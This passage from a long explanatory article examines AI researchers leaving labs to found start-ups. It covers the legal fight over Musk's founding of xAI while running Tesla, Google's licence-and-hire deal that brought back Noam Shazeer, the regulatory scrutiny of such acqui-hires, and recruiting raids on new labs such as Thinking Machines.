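- Did taking it put the person in conflict with their duties to the company?

A court weighs the answers together, and no single one decides the case. Robert Broz, a director of Cellular Information Systems, also owned a mobile-phone company that bought a licence covering part of Michigan. The seller had never offered the licence to Cellular Information Systems, which had recently come out of bankruptcy and was selling licences rather than buying them. Broz asked several of its directors informally, and they said the company was not interested. The court ruled for Broz, saying he had no duty to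 present the opportunity formally to the board, although doing so would have given him a kind of safe harbour.

Since 2000 Delaware law has also let a corporation renounce in advance its interest in specified business opportunities, or classes of them, in its charter or by a board decision. Venture capital firms often ask for such waivers because their partners sit on the boards of several companies in the same field. If Tesla's board had renounced Tesla's interest in general-purpose chatbots before Musk founded xAI, his position would have been much stronger, though shareholders could still have challenged the directors' reasons.

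Officers may also prepare to compete before they resign. In Science Accessories v. Summagraphics (1980), the Delaware Supreme Court held that employees could plan a competing company while still in their jobs and did not have to tell their employer. They lose this protection if they take trade secrets, solicit the employer's customers before leaving or conspire to bring about a mass resignation of key staff. The rule covers only preparation, so it doesn't protect an officer who has opened the new business while still holding the old job, and Musk has never left Tesla.

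### Was xAI Tesla's opportunity?

Tesla could have afforded a lab like xAI in 2023. It held about $23 billion in cash and short-term investments that summer, and Musk told analysts he expected Tesla to spend more than $1 billion within a year on Dojo, its supercomputer project. xAI's first large fundraising, $6 billion, came in May 2024. Frontier labs have since needed far more money, but a court would consider what Tesla could afford when Musk took the opportunity.

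Musk supplied much of the shareholders' evidence that xAI's work falls within Tesla's line of business. KJK's *Cleveland Retirement Fund Sues Elon Musk for Stealing AI Assets from Tesla* (2024) notes that he has repeatedly called Tesla an AI company. Under Guth, a line of business is also defined broadly, to include work for which a company already has the knowledge, experience and ability, and Tesla had AI engineers, training clusters and a chip programme. Musk's best answer is that a chatbot is a different product from a car or a robot, with different customers. That distinction has weakened because Tesla now offers xAI's chatbot, Grok, in its cars.

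The hardest question is whether Tesla had an interest or expectation, and Musk and the board concentrated on it. They argued that the shareholders had failed to show that Tesla had "any legitimate interest" in developing an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors* (2025). Guth had been offered a drinks company, but nobody had offered Tesla a lab, and Musk created xAI with his own money and recruits. The shareholders pointed to his failed attempt to merge OpenAI into Tesla. According to OpenAI's account of his departure, he also told the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, which helps the shareholders' case. If he thought in 2018 that Tesla was the right place for such work, its shareholders could reasonably expect him at least to ask the board before doing it elsewhere.

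Tesla shareholders suing Musk said that at least 11 employees had left Tesla for xAI and that Musk had sent Nvidia processors meant for Tesla to X, according to National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion*. Musk replied publicly that Tesla had nowhere to switch the chips on, so they would have sat in a warehouse. He also said that one of the engineers would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. Both explanations may be true, but they show how often he had to choose which of his companies would get something both could use.

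Musk's threat of January 2024 is awkward for his defence. It frightened shareholders because AI was central to their valuation of Tesla, but his lawyers needed xAI's kind of AI to fall outside Tesla's business. Electrek (2024) reports that one of the lawsuits claimed the threat itself was a breach of duty. Musk could reconcile the two positions by saying that robots and driverless cars belong to Tesla and chatbots do not. But then the doctrine would probably forbid him to build robots elsewhere, as he threatened in the post, unless he resigned first.

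On the public evidence, the shareholders have the better case that Tesla could afford to pursue the opportunity and that Musk had a conflict of interest, and a reasonable case that xAI falls within Tesla's line of business. They could still lose on whether Tesla had an interest or expectancy in the opportunity. If they won, a court could in principle order Musk to give Tesla his stake in xAI, as Guth had to give Loft his stake in Pepsi.

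### Why researchers who found labs rarely face this claim

The doctrine applies mainly to directors and officers. A chief scientist or a vice president of research may count as an officer, but most people who leave to start a lab are not officers. An ordinary employee who resigns before raising money or hiring anyone faces little risk under it.

It is also hard to say what such a founder has taken. Investors in a spinoff are usually funding particular people, and would not have given the same money to the old lab. Many founders leave to pursue a plan their employer rejected, as in Klepper and Thompson's account of disagreements, and that employer will struggle to show that it had an interest in the plan. When Amodei's group left in 2020, OpenAI announced that it supported their new project. If an employer sued after such an announcement, the founder could cite it to argue, as Broz did, that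 the company had no interest in the opportunity.

The doctrine could apply to a chief technology officer who, while still in office, took a supply of chips or an investment offered to the lab and diverted it to a new company. Musk's case is unusual because he kept his job. A researcher who can't run two labs at once has to leave the first to start the second, and leaving removes most of the legal risk.

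### The lawsuits

Tesla announced in April 2024 that it would ask shareholders to approve a move from Delaware to Texas and a bylaw requiring anyone who sued on the company's behalf to do so in Texas. Three lawsuits reached the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, before the vote, and the court's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) sets out their allegations. The first, which an investor called Michael Perry filed on 24 May, was originally about insider trading. On 10 June Rhode Island's public pension fund accused Musk of taking a corporate opportunity by founding xAI. On 13 June the Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two other investors sued over xAI's founding, its hiring of Tesla staff, and its alleged use of Tesla's chips and data. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Is Taking Value From Tesla, Shareholder Suit Says* (2024) reports that they called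 it "preposterous" that a chief executive could start a competing company with his board's evident approval.

Hours later, holders of 63 per cent of Tesla's shares approved the move and the bylaw.

Kathaleen McCormick, the judge who had twice rejected Musk's pay, handled the cases until spring 2026. After lawyers for Musk and Tesla accused her of bias, she reassigned the remaining litigation by random draw, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026). The new judge, Bonnie David, dismissed all three suits on 13 April 2026. She held that the Texas bylaw applied even though the investors had sued before it took effect. Tesla had announced the bylaw before they filed, shareholders had approved it, and the cases had barely begun. She did not decide whether xAI was a business opportunity that belonged to Tesla.

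The investors could try again in Texas. According to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects “Race to the Courthouse”*, David read Delaware's statute on such moves as settling which law applies to earlier events, not which court hears the case. A Texas judge might therefore still apply the four questions from Broz to Musk's conduct in 2023. But in May 2025 Tesla used a new Texas law to require anyone suing on its behalf to hold, alone or in a group, at least 3 per cent of its shares, a stake worth roughly $40 billion by that autumn. Apart from Musk, only Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street on Glass Lewis' list of the largest holders met the requirement alone. If the rule applies to these claims, pension funds would need the help of very large investors to bring them.

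On 13 May the investors asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk* (2026). The appeal still appears to be pending. Even if the investors win the appeal, Musk and the directors can still argue that they should have asked Tesla's board to sue before suing on the company's behalf.

### xAI joins SpaceX and loses its founders

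While the lawsuits were pending, Musk put xAI inside larger companies he controlled. It merged with X in March 2025, and on 2 February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, announced that it had acquired the combined business. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Musk said he wanted to build data centres in space. The merger also gave an expensive lab the backing of a company with large revenues, and it turned Tesla's investment in xAI into a small stake in SpaceX. Musk already held a large majority of the votes at SpaceX, far more control than he had asked for at Tesla. If Tesla wins its claim to xAI, a court will have to decide what part of SpaceX the claim covers.

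Musk's co-founders left xAI even though he controlled it. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy left in early 2025. Igor Babuschkin left that August to start an investment firm with an interest in AI safety, and Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of Lyme disease. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba announced their departures within about a day of each other, a week after the SpaceX deal. By then, six of the twelve founders (a group that includes Musk) had gone. According to press reports, the other five had left by the end of March, leaving only Musk.

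xAI had sued OpenAI after losing staff to it, but it could not make its own founders stay either. The merger may have made leaving easier, because it turned their xAI shares into shares in a company that was preparing to go public. Some may also have left because Musk was reorganising the lab, or because he wanted them to go. He wrote in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

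## Google, Character.AI and the price of bringing founders back

Tesla offered Musk shares to keep him, while Google paid to bring back Noam Shazeer after he had resigned and co-founded the AI start-up Character.AI. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay the start-up about $2.7 billion, and Shazeer returned. Less than two years later he left again, this time for OpenAI.

Shazeer first joined Google in 2000. In 2017 he and seven colleagues published the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. He then built a chatbot called Meena with another Google researcher, Daniel De Freitas. In a memo, he predicted that it could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. Kruppa and Thomas (2024), in *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius*, report that Google's executives refused to release Meena, citing concerns about safety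 and fairness. Both men resigned in 2021, although Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had personally asked them to stay. Contrary Research quotes Shazeer as saying that leaving was "the next step to get [the] technology out there to billions of users".

Character.AI offered chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in March 2023, but it had no reliable income and struggled to pay for developing its technology. By 2024 Shazeer was looking for more money and sounding out possible buyers, including Meta. The search ended with the Google deal, and Shazeer went on to co-lead Google's Gemini models.

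Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI on 18 June 2026. *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (Moyo, 2026) reports Altman's reply that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began, and that it "only took 10 years". Shazeer gave no public reason for leaving. Kahn doubts that he left mainly for money, since he was already very rich, although OpenAI was preparing to go public and its shares might rise a great deal. Current and former DeepMind employees told Kahn that the lab was bureaucratic and highly risk-averse, much as Shazeer had complained in 2021. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 makes the same argument, which is partly guesswork about his motives, in *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026). It adds that new chat products at Google still needed months of review by several departments.

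### What the money bought

Shazeer announced his departure 22 and a half months after the deal, so Google paid about $120 million for each month of his stay, or $1.44 billion a year. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, asked in 2024, "Is he 20 times as good as other people?" He might not need to be to justify the price. If a company spends $50 billion a year on computing for AI, a researcher whose ideas make that computing 3 per cent more productive is worth $1.5 billion a year to it. Shazeer has done this kind of work before, helping to develop "mixture of experts", a design that saves computation by using only part of a model for each word.

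The monthly figure is misleading because most of the money went to other people. According to Kruppa and Thomas, it bought out Character.AI's investors and employees and helped fund the company's continued operations. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reports that investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round. At that price the whole company was worth roughly $2.5 billion, so Google paid about as much as an outright purchase might have cost. Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from his stake. Each $100 million comes to $4.4 million a month, but that money was for his shares in a company he had built, not for his work at Google.

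The amount Shazeer received also differs from what Google paid for his return. The deal included De Freitas, about 30 colleagues and a licence to Character.AI's technology. If Google valued those at $1 billion, it paid the other $1.7 billion for Shazeer, or about $76 million a month. The licence may have been worth very little, since people working on AI at Google told the Wall Street Journal they did not know what the company would do with the technology. Many at Google thought Shazeer was the main reason for the payment.

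Google keeps whatever he contributed to Gemini, and his colleagues keep what they learned from him. But Google lost his judgement about which ideas to pursue and his ability to attract other sought-after scientists, both of which Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* identifies as strengths of top researchers.

No payment in 2024 could have bound Shazeer to stay permanently. Google could have made part of the money conditional on his staying for a set period, but Kahn presumes that any such period had ended. Buying Character.AI outright might have protected Google more, because California lets people who sell a business promise not to compete with the buyer. Google emphasised, in a statement quoted by WKZO, that it had "no ownership stake" in Character.AI. That helps Google argue that it did not take over a competitor, but it would make it harder to argue that Shazeer had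 sold it a business. His contract is not public, so it isn't clear whether Google asked him to promise not to compete.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Google's agreement was a licence-and-hire deal, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its founders and some of its researchers without buying the company. The start-up uses much of the licence fee to pay its investors and carries on under new managers. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up can keep using its technology.

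Character.AI appointed its top lawyer, Dominic Perella, as interim chief executive. It kept about 100 of its 130 staff and still had more than 20 million monthly users. But Perella told the Financial Times that the company had largely given up competing with better-funded rivals to build large language models, according to Capital Brief's *Character.ai quits AI model race after $4b Google deal* (the headline is in Australian dollars). It planned to focus on its chatbots, which it could run on other companies' models, such as Meta's Llama.

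The form of these deals matters because the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the US government of large acquisitions before completing them. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) gives the main threshold as $133.9 million, about a twentieth of what Google paid. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) explains that the act covers purchases of assets, voting shares or control of an unincorporated business, but companies argue that hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence is none of these. Both sides benefit from avoiding a long review, during which a start-up that is short of money may lose its best people.

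The government can investigate a deal even if the companies did not have to report it. Sisco reported in *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (2025) that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI agreement to avoid review.

Large companies have made similar deals with other start-ups. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders of Inflection, which had its own model and a chatbot called Pi, along with 70 of its employees. Microsoft paid $620 million for a licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to the American Action Forum. That June, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, a start-up valued at more than $1 billion, and about two-thirds of its staff. In 2025 Google licensed technology from the coding start-up Windsurf and hired its chief executive and some of its employees, again without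 taking a stake. Meta, by contrast, took a 49 per cent stake in Scale AI, according to Asianet Newsable, and also hired its chief executive. LexisNexis puts the cost of that deal at about $15 billion and reports that by January 2026 regulators had examined such deals but had not unwound any.

When Microsoft hired Inflection's team, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reasoned that it had acquired the team's "collective know-how", which might be enough by itself to count as a business, according to Bird & Bird. The CMA could therefore review the deal as a merger. It cleared the deal in September 2024 because it saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition, according to its *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Legal Era reports that it made no decision because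 the seven countries that had referred the case withdrew their requests. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, called the deal a "de facto takeover". Although Microsoft kept the team, it is risky to assume after these findings that hiring a team escapes merger law in Europe.

US regulators are considering whether to change their filing rules. In March 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department warned in their *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) that some of these deals leave a company "intact but not competitively viable". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that his staff had got better at spotting the deals early, which matters because completed ones are hard to unwind. He also said that companies no longer needed to structure deals this way, because he would not hold up a legal merger. The FTC hoped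 to propose a new rule by the end of 2026, but DLA Piper (2026) expects the old rules to remain in force for a considerable time because the public must first have a chance to comment.

### How buy-backs strengthen a threat to leave

Researchers who see a founder return on these terms have more reason to leave. In the earlier bargaining example, a lab was worth 100 with its founder and 60 without, and a spinoff was worth 25 to the founder. Suppose the 25 is an average, with a one-in-four chance that the spinoff succeeds and makes the founder 70, and a three-in-four chance that it fails and the founder takes a job worth 10.

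If large companies buy back half of the teams that fail, on terms worth 30 to the founder, failure is worth 20 on average instead of 10, and the value of the spinoff rises from 25 to 32.5. If the founder and the original lab split the gain from staying together evenly, the founder's share rises from 32.5 to 36.25. The effect can be larger under the outside-option principle. If the lab carries on as normal during the dispute, the founder gets 25 by staying, so a spinoff worth 25 adds nothing to the founder's share. But the lab has to match a spinoff worth 32.5. The founder therefore gains 7.5 without leaving, because other companies are willing to rescue failed start-ups.

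Each buy-back can still make sense to the company that pays for it. Shazeer had already left Google, so by 2024 it could only pay for his return or do without him. A company that never rehired employees who left to found start-ups would give its staff less reason to leave, but it would struggle to keep to that policy after falling behind a competitor, as Google had after ChatGPT. The policy would also achieve little if other companies bought the start-ups instead, and Shazeer had already approached Meta.

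Few researchers can count on an offer like Shazeer's, however. He had helped invent the transformer, and Character.AI had millions of users. A less famous founder whose start-up runs out of money may get only an ordinary job offer, in which case Shazeer's example does little to strengthen other researchers' threats to leave.

### The number of labs

Buy-backs can raise or lower the number of independent labs. The prospect of one encourages people to found labs and investors to fund them, since investors may profit even if the lab can't compete. But buy-backs also end the independence of labs that might have survived. In the long run, the number of independent labs is the number founded each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay independent. If people found four labs a year and each stays independent for three years, there are 12. If buy-backs raise the number founded to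 five a year but cut the time they stay independent to two years, there are only 10. People would have to found six a year to keep the total at 12.

These deals have probably caused only a small direct loss of competition at the frontier. Character.AI was already struggling to pay for its models, so it might have stopped training them even without Google's deal. The British regulator did not think losing Inflection as an independent developer would do much harm. Windsurf made coding tools and Scale AI supplied training data, so neither was a frontier lab. According to Huxiu (虎嗅网), Gemini caught up with ChatGPT on several tests while Shazeer co-led it. A stronger Google may have put more pressure on OpenAI than Character.AI would have on its own.

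The loss could be greater among start-ups that might have reached the frontier later. Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, has warned that companies may hire talented people mainly to keep them from competitors. That warning doesn't fit Shazeer's case well, because Google put him to work. Ferguson thinks AI companies are more likely to buy technology to improve their own products than to eliminate a competitor. But an independent developer disappears whatever the buyer's motive. These deals have probably strengthened the largest companies and left fewer independent challengers, though nobody knows how many labs exist because their founders expected to be bought back if they failed.

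### Did Google lose him because it was careful?

Unlike Amodei's group, who left OpenAI because they wanted more caution, Shazeer left Google in 2021 because he wanted to release a chatbot that its executives considered unready. Google appears to have been a careful employer that lost him to a faster start-up.

Google also had commercial reasons to wait, though its executives may have been sincere about safety too. Shazeer had predicted that the chatbot could replace the search engine, Google's core business, and a company with billions of users had more to lose from an embarrassing product than a start-up did.

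Some caution was justified. Character.AI's staff increasingly had to stop customers from using its chatbots for romantic role-play, which the founders had not intended. Huang and Martineau report in *Before Google’s $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning* that employees also worried about how the products were affecting children. Although Google had refused to release Meena to the public, the same researchers were still able to release a chatbot elsewhere, under the supervision of a much smaller company.

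Google later came to agree with Shazeer. Its co-founder Sergey Brin, who was key to bringing him back, said in 2024 that the company had been too timid and was now launching AI as fast as it could. ChatGPT probably influenced this change more than Shazeer's resignation did, since Google had let him leave in 2021 rather than release his chatbot. But Google then gave Shazeer, who had quit because the company was too slow, a leading role in developing its most important models.

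## New labs since 2024 and the raids on their founders

Character.AI's founders returned to Google three years after leaving it. Since 2024, senior people from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have founded several labs with more funding than Character.AI had, some of which raised more than $1 billion before they had anything to sell. Larger companies have hired some of these founders away too, in one case eight months after the new lab opened.

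TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026) attributes the new start-ups partly to the big labs' commercial goals, which leave researchers less room to explore. Investors believe that people who have worked on frontier AI know what the established labs are neglecting. Some founders also think customers prefer a neutral supplier. The founders of Recursive Intelligence, which makes AI tools for designing chips, expected chip manufacturers to trust them more than a competitor such as Google.

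| Lab | Founder and former lab | Launched | First funding and valuation | Stated aim | Competes at the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | June 2024 | $1bn at $5bn | Superintelligence that is safe | Intends to, but had no public model by early 2026 |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, Google DeepMind | 2024 | $130m over two rounds, at $555m | Coding agents at first, then open frontier models | Intends to |
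| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, OpenAI | February 2025 | $2bn at $12bn | AI that people can adapt and work with | Partly, with a model that trails the best |
| Periodic Labs | William Fedus, OpenAI | 2025 | $300m, valuation undisclosed | Automated laboratories | No, applied science |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, Meta | Late 2025 | $1.03bn at $3.5bn before the investment | Models of the physical world | No, a different method |
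| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | $1.1bn at $5.1bn | AI that learns from experience | No, a different method |
| Mirendil | Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, Anthropic | By early 2026 | Reported talks for $175m at $1bn | AI for scientific research | No known frontier model |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, Google | August 2026 | $1.2bn, valuation undisclosed | Automating research, starting with machine learning | Not with a general model so far |

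The Mirendil figures are the least certain, because they come from press reports about a round that was still under negotiation. Discovery Loop's total comes from *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026), which gives no valuation. *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions an August Business Insider report that put the valuation at around $10 billion.

Investors in these first rounds were buying little except a team. Thinking Machines had not released a product when they valued it at $12 billion. If that figure included the $2 billion they had just invested, they valued the rest of the company at $10 billion. Murati had brought about 20 people with her from OpenAI, according to the technology site Verdict, which works out to about $500 million per person. The offers Meta later made them look less strange in comparison.

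### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati, the former chief technology officer of OpenAI, left in September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines in February 2025. John Schulman, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic only in August 2024, became chief scientist. Barret Zoph, who had helped run the training that turns OpenAI's raw models into usable products, became chief technology officer. The other co-founders included Andrew Tulloch, Luke Metz and Lilian Weng.

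Press reports in 2025 said Murati had unusual control over Thinking Machines. Her board vote counted for one more than all the other directors' votes combined, so on a board of five she would have had five votes to their four. The founding team's shares carried 100 times the votes of ordinary shares, and the founders had agreed to let her vote them. Under these terms, nobody could dismiss her the way four directors had dismissed OpenAI's chief executive while she worked there, or buy the company without her consent.

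Meta tried to buy it that year. Meta's latest models had disappointed, and Mark Zuckerberg was recruiting for a new "superintelligence" lab under Alexandr Wang, whom he had hired from Scale AI. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, accepted about $250 million over four years after turning down an offer of half as much.

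Murati refused to sell. According to the Wall Street Journal, Meta then approached more than a dozen of her roughly 50 employees. The newspaper reported that Meta's offer to Tulloch could have been worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if Meta's shares did extremely well. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch, who had spent much of his career at Meta, turned the offer down in the summer but joined Meta in October. The terms he accepted are not public.

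Murati's votes protected the company from a sale, as intended. But no voting arrangement can stop a buyer who mainly wants the people from hiring them one at a time.

### The exits of January 2026

On Wednesday 14 January 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that Zoph, Metz and a third member of the founding team, Sam Schoenholz, were returning to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) gives both companies' accounts of Zoph's departure, which differ. Murati told her staff that the company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to the publication Core Memory. Simo wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was considering leaving, that Murati fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics. Simo said publicly that the hiring had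 been "in the works for several weeks".

These accounts could both be true, since Murati could have had a complaint about Zoph's conduct and also have decided to act because he was about to join a competitor. Neither company published evidence on the allegation, and Zoph did not give Fortune his account, so outsiders have no good way to judge it. Thinking Machines does not seem to have tried to bargain with him. If the hiring had already taken several weeks, he may not have wanted anything from the company by then.

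At least two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were reported to be leaving the next day. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with Thinking Machines staff told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mainly about money, and that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The former researcher also described frustration over Thinking Machines' unclear product plans, though this had recently eased, and guessed that Simo saw a chance to damage the company's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. Thinking Machines was then seeking money at a valuation of $50 billion, so the departures came at a very bad time for it.

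None of the three co-founders stayed long with the company that had hired them:

- Zoph left OpenAI in June, after five months in which he had led its sales of AI to businesses. TIC's en la Web's *Barret Zoph se va otra vez de OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed the departure without giving a reason. In August Google made him a vice-president of research, and a spokesman quoted in 凤凰网's *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发* (2026) said he would work on reinforcement learning and post-training for Gemini.
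- Metz moved to Meta's superintelligence lab that same month, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).
- Tulloch was leaving Meta by early September, eleven months after he arrived. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, cites a single unnamed source, who said he had waited until Meta launched its Muse models.

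Simo, who had recruited Zoph and Metz, stepped down from OpenAI in July for health reasons.

Thinking Machines kept going without them. Murati replaced Zoph with Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the widely used programming tool PyTorch, and in March Nvidia agreed to supply the company with at least a gigawatt of its next-generation chips. In July the company released its first large model, Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). Anyone can download the weights. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the company admitted Inkling was not the best model available and designed it for firms to adapt to their own needs.

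Weng returned to OpenAI two weeks later, after months of serious illness. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) describes her as exchanging the pressure of a start-up for a more structured workplace. Some departures, like hers, are not raids. By November a third of the team had left, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко).

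Investors were still interested. In September, *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* (The Information) put the valuation under discussion at $40 billion or more. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) gives the size of the round as $5–6 billion. The company was still preparing the round in November, so no one had yet invested on these terms. If the deal closes, the company will be worth more than three times what it was in July 2025, despite losing at least four co-founders. Either investors value Murati and the remaining team far more than those who left, or a working model and a supply of chips have made the company less dependent on any of these people. Valuations of AI companies in general have also risen since July 2025.

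### Why the new labs are easier to raid

A spinoff exists because its founders could leave their old lab and take colleagues with them. California law also lets the spinoff's own staff do this, and the new lab has far fewer resources to recover from losing them.

Suppose a researcher's departure would lower a lab's value by 30, and she has an offer elsewhere worth 10. If she and the lab evenly split the gain from her staying, she can bargain for (30 + 10)/2, or 20, whatever the lab's size. That is 2 per cent of a lab worth 1,000 but half of a spinoff worth 40, where the other founders will also want to be paid.

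If Meta now offers her 35, she is worth more to Meta than to either lab, and neither should match the offer. Without her, the large lab is still worth 970, but the spinoff is worth only 10. Meta may have good reason to pay so much, since a better training method is worth more to a company that can use it on a huge number of chips. It may also gain from weakening a competitor, whether or not it intends to.

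Kahn and Goldman point to several practical disadvantages. New labs cannot pay many people the cash salaries that Meta, Google and OpenAI offer. Their shares could become very valuable, but employees may have to wait years to sell them, whereas Google and Meta have let some researchers turn shares into cash within months. Nvidia also gives priority to large buyers of chips. Researchers who want to see their work in use may prefer a company that already has customers.

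Large labs can survive losing more leaders than most start-ups could. 凤凰网's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026) counts at least 11 senior executives and project leaders who left OpenAI between April and mid-July 2026, including three who ran its Stargate data-centre project and went to Meta. OpenAI still released new frontier models that autumn. xAI lost all of Musk's co-founders but had SpaceX to pay its bills.

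Safe Superintelligence lost only one founder, its chief executive, Daniel Gross. Gross, an investor and entrepreneur, had started the company with Sutskever and Daniel Levy. By April 2025 it was valued at $32 billion, although it had no product. Meta tried to buy it, Sutskever refused, and Gross left for Meta at the end of June. That November, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had said no to Meta but that his co-founder "in some sense said yes". He added that Gross got a lot of ready cash from the move and was the only person from the company to join Meta.

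Sutskever, who led the research, took over as chief executive, and the research team stayed. Gross was probably easier to replace than a scientist like Zoph would have been, but the company has published so little that outsiders can't measure the effect of his departure.

Murati lost co-founders despite having more power than almost any other chief executive in the industry, but giving investors more control doesn't seem to prevent departures either. H Company, a French start-up whose founders included former DeepMind researchers, raised $220 million in 2024 and then lost three of its five co-founders. They cited "operational differences", but Verdict reported a view that investors had too much say over the company's direction.

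### How many people Google DeepMind is losing

Famous departures are a poor measure of how often researchers leave, because the press reports those who leave and ignores the thousands who stay. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, tried to count both groups, using public information compiled in August 2026 on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

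In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people in these roles for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Of those who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. The remaining 40 per cent covers all other destinations, including new labs. DeepMind's share of the hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26.

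Current and former staff gave Nolan several reasons for leaving. Rivals were offering more cash, and shares in OpenAI or Anthropic might soon be worth much more. Morale had suffered because Google was behind in the AI race. People who had joined to do research were working on products instead. Since 2025, DeepMind had also delayed some sensitive papers by six months, a serious problem for scientists whose reputations depend on publishing.

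The ratios exaggerate the difference in retention between DeepMind and its younger competitors. If two labs with 1,000 researchers each lose 100 a year, an employee is equally likely to leave either. But if one hires 200 people a year and the other hires 1,000, their ratios of hires to departures are 2 to 1 and 10 to 1. Anthropic's technical staff has grown by about 152 per cent a year since 2022 and DeepMind's by 27 per cent, so much of Anthropic's higher ratio comes from hiring. It would be fairer to compare the percentage of staff who leave each year. DeepMind's latest ratio also covers only part of a quarter, because Zeki collected its data in August.

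Zeki found a "net loss" in language models and related systems because 19.2 per cent of leavers but only 15.6 per cent of joiners specialised in them. These percentages don't show that DeepMind has fewer such specialists. If two people joined for each one who left over the whole year, about 31 specialists arrived for every 19 who left. The number of specialists would fall only if DeepMind hired fewer than about 1.2 people per leaver. The figures do show a loss of experience if the newcomers know less than the people they replace.

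Zeki also reports that 13 of the 29 authors it counts on the AlphaFold2 paper have left. That is about 11 per cent a year over the five years since publication, which would not be remarkable at most technology companies. The number matters more because John Jumper and two of his colleagues left for the same competitor in one summer.

The biggest gap in the data is that they leave out managers and executives. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, would presumably not appear in them. Public profiles are also often out of date, and someone on a year's garden leave could show up as having left long before starting another job. The data support the view that DeepMind finds it harder to keep researchers than it did in 2023, but they don't show how much harder it is to keep the few whose departure would seriously hurt the lab.

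### Alphabet's share in Discovery Loop

In August 2026, Dean left Google after 27 years to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. Dean and Vinyals had been leading Gemini (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*). The same day, Demis Hassabis handed daily management of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

IBTimes UK's *Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean Quits After 27 Years* (2026) describes Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a backer of the new lab from the start. Alphabet also joined the $1.2 billion round that closed in December. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led that round, and more than 200 individuals took part, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun.

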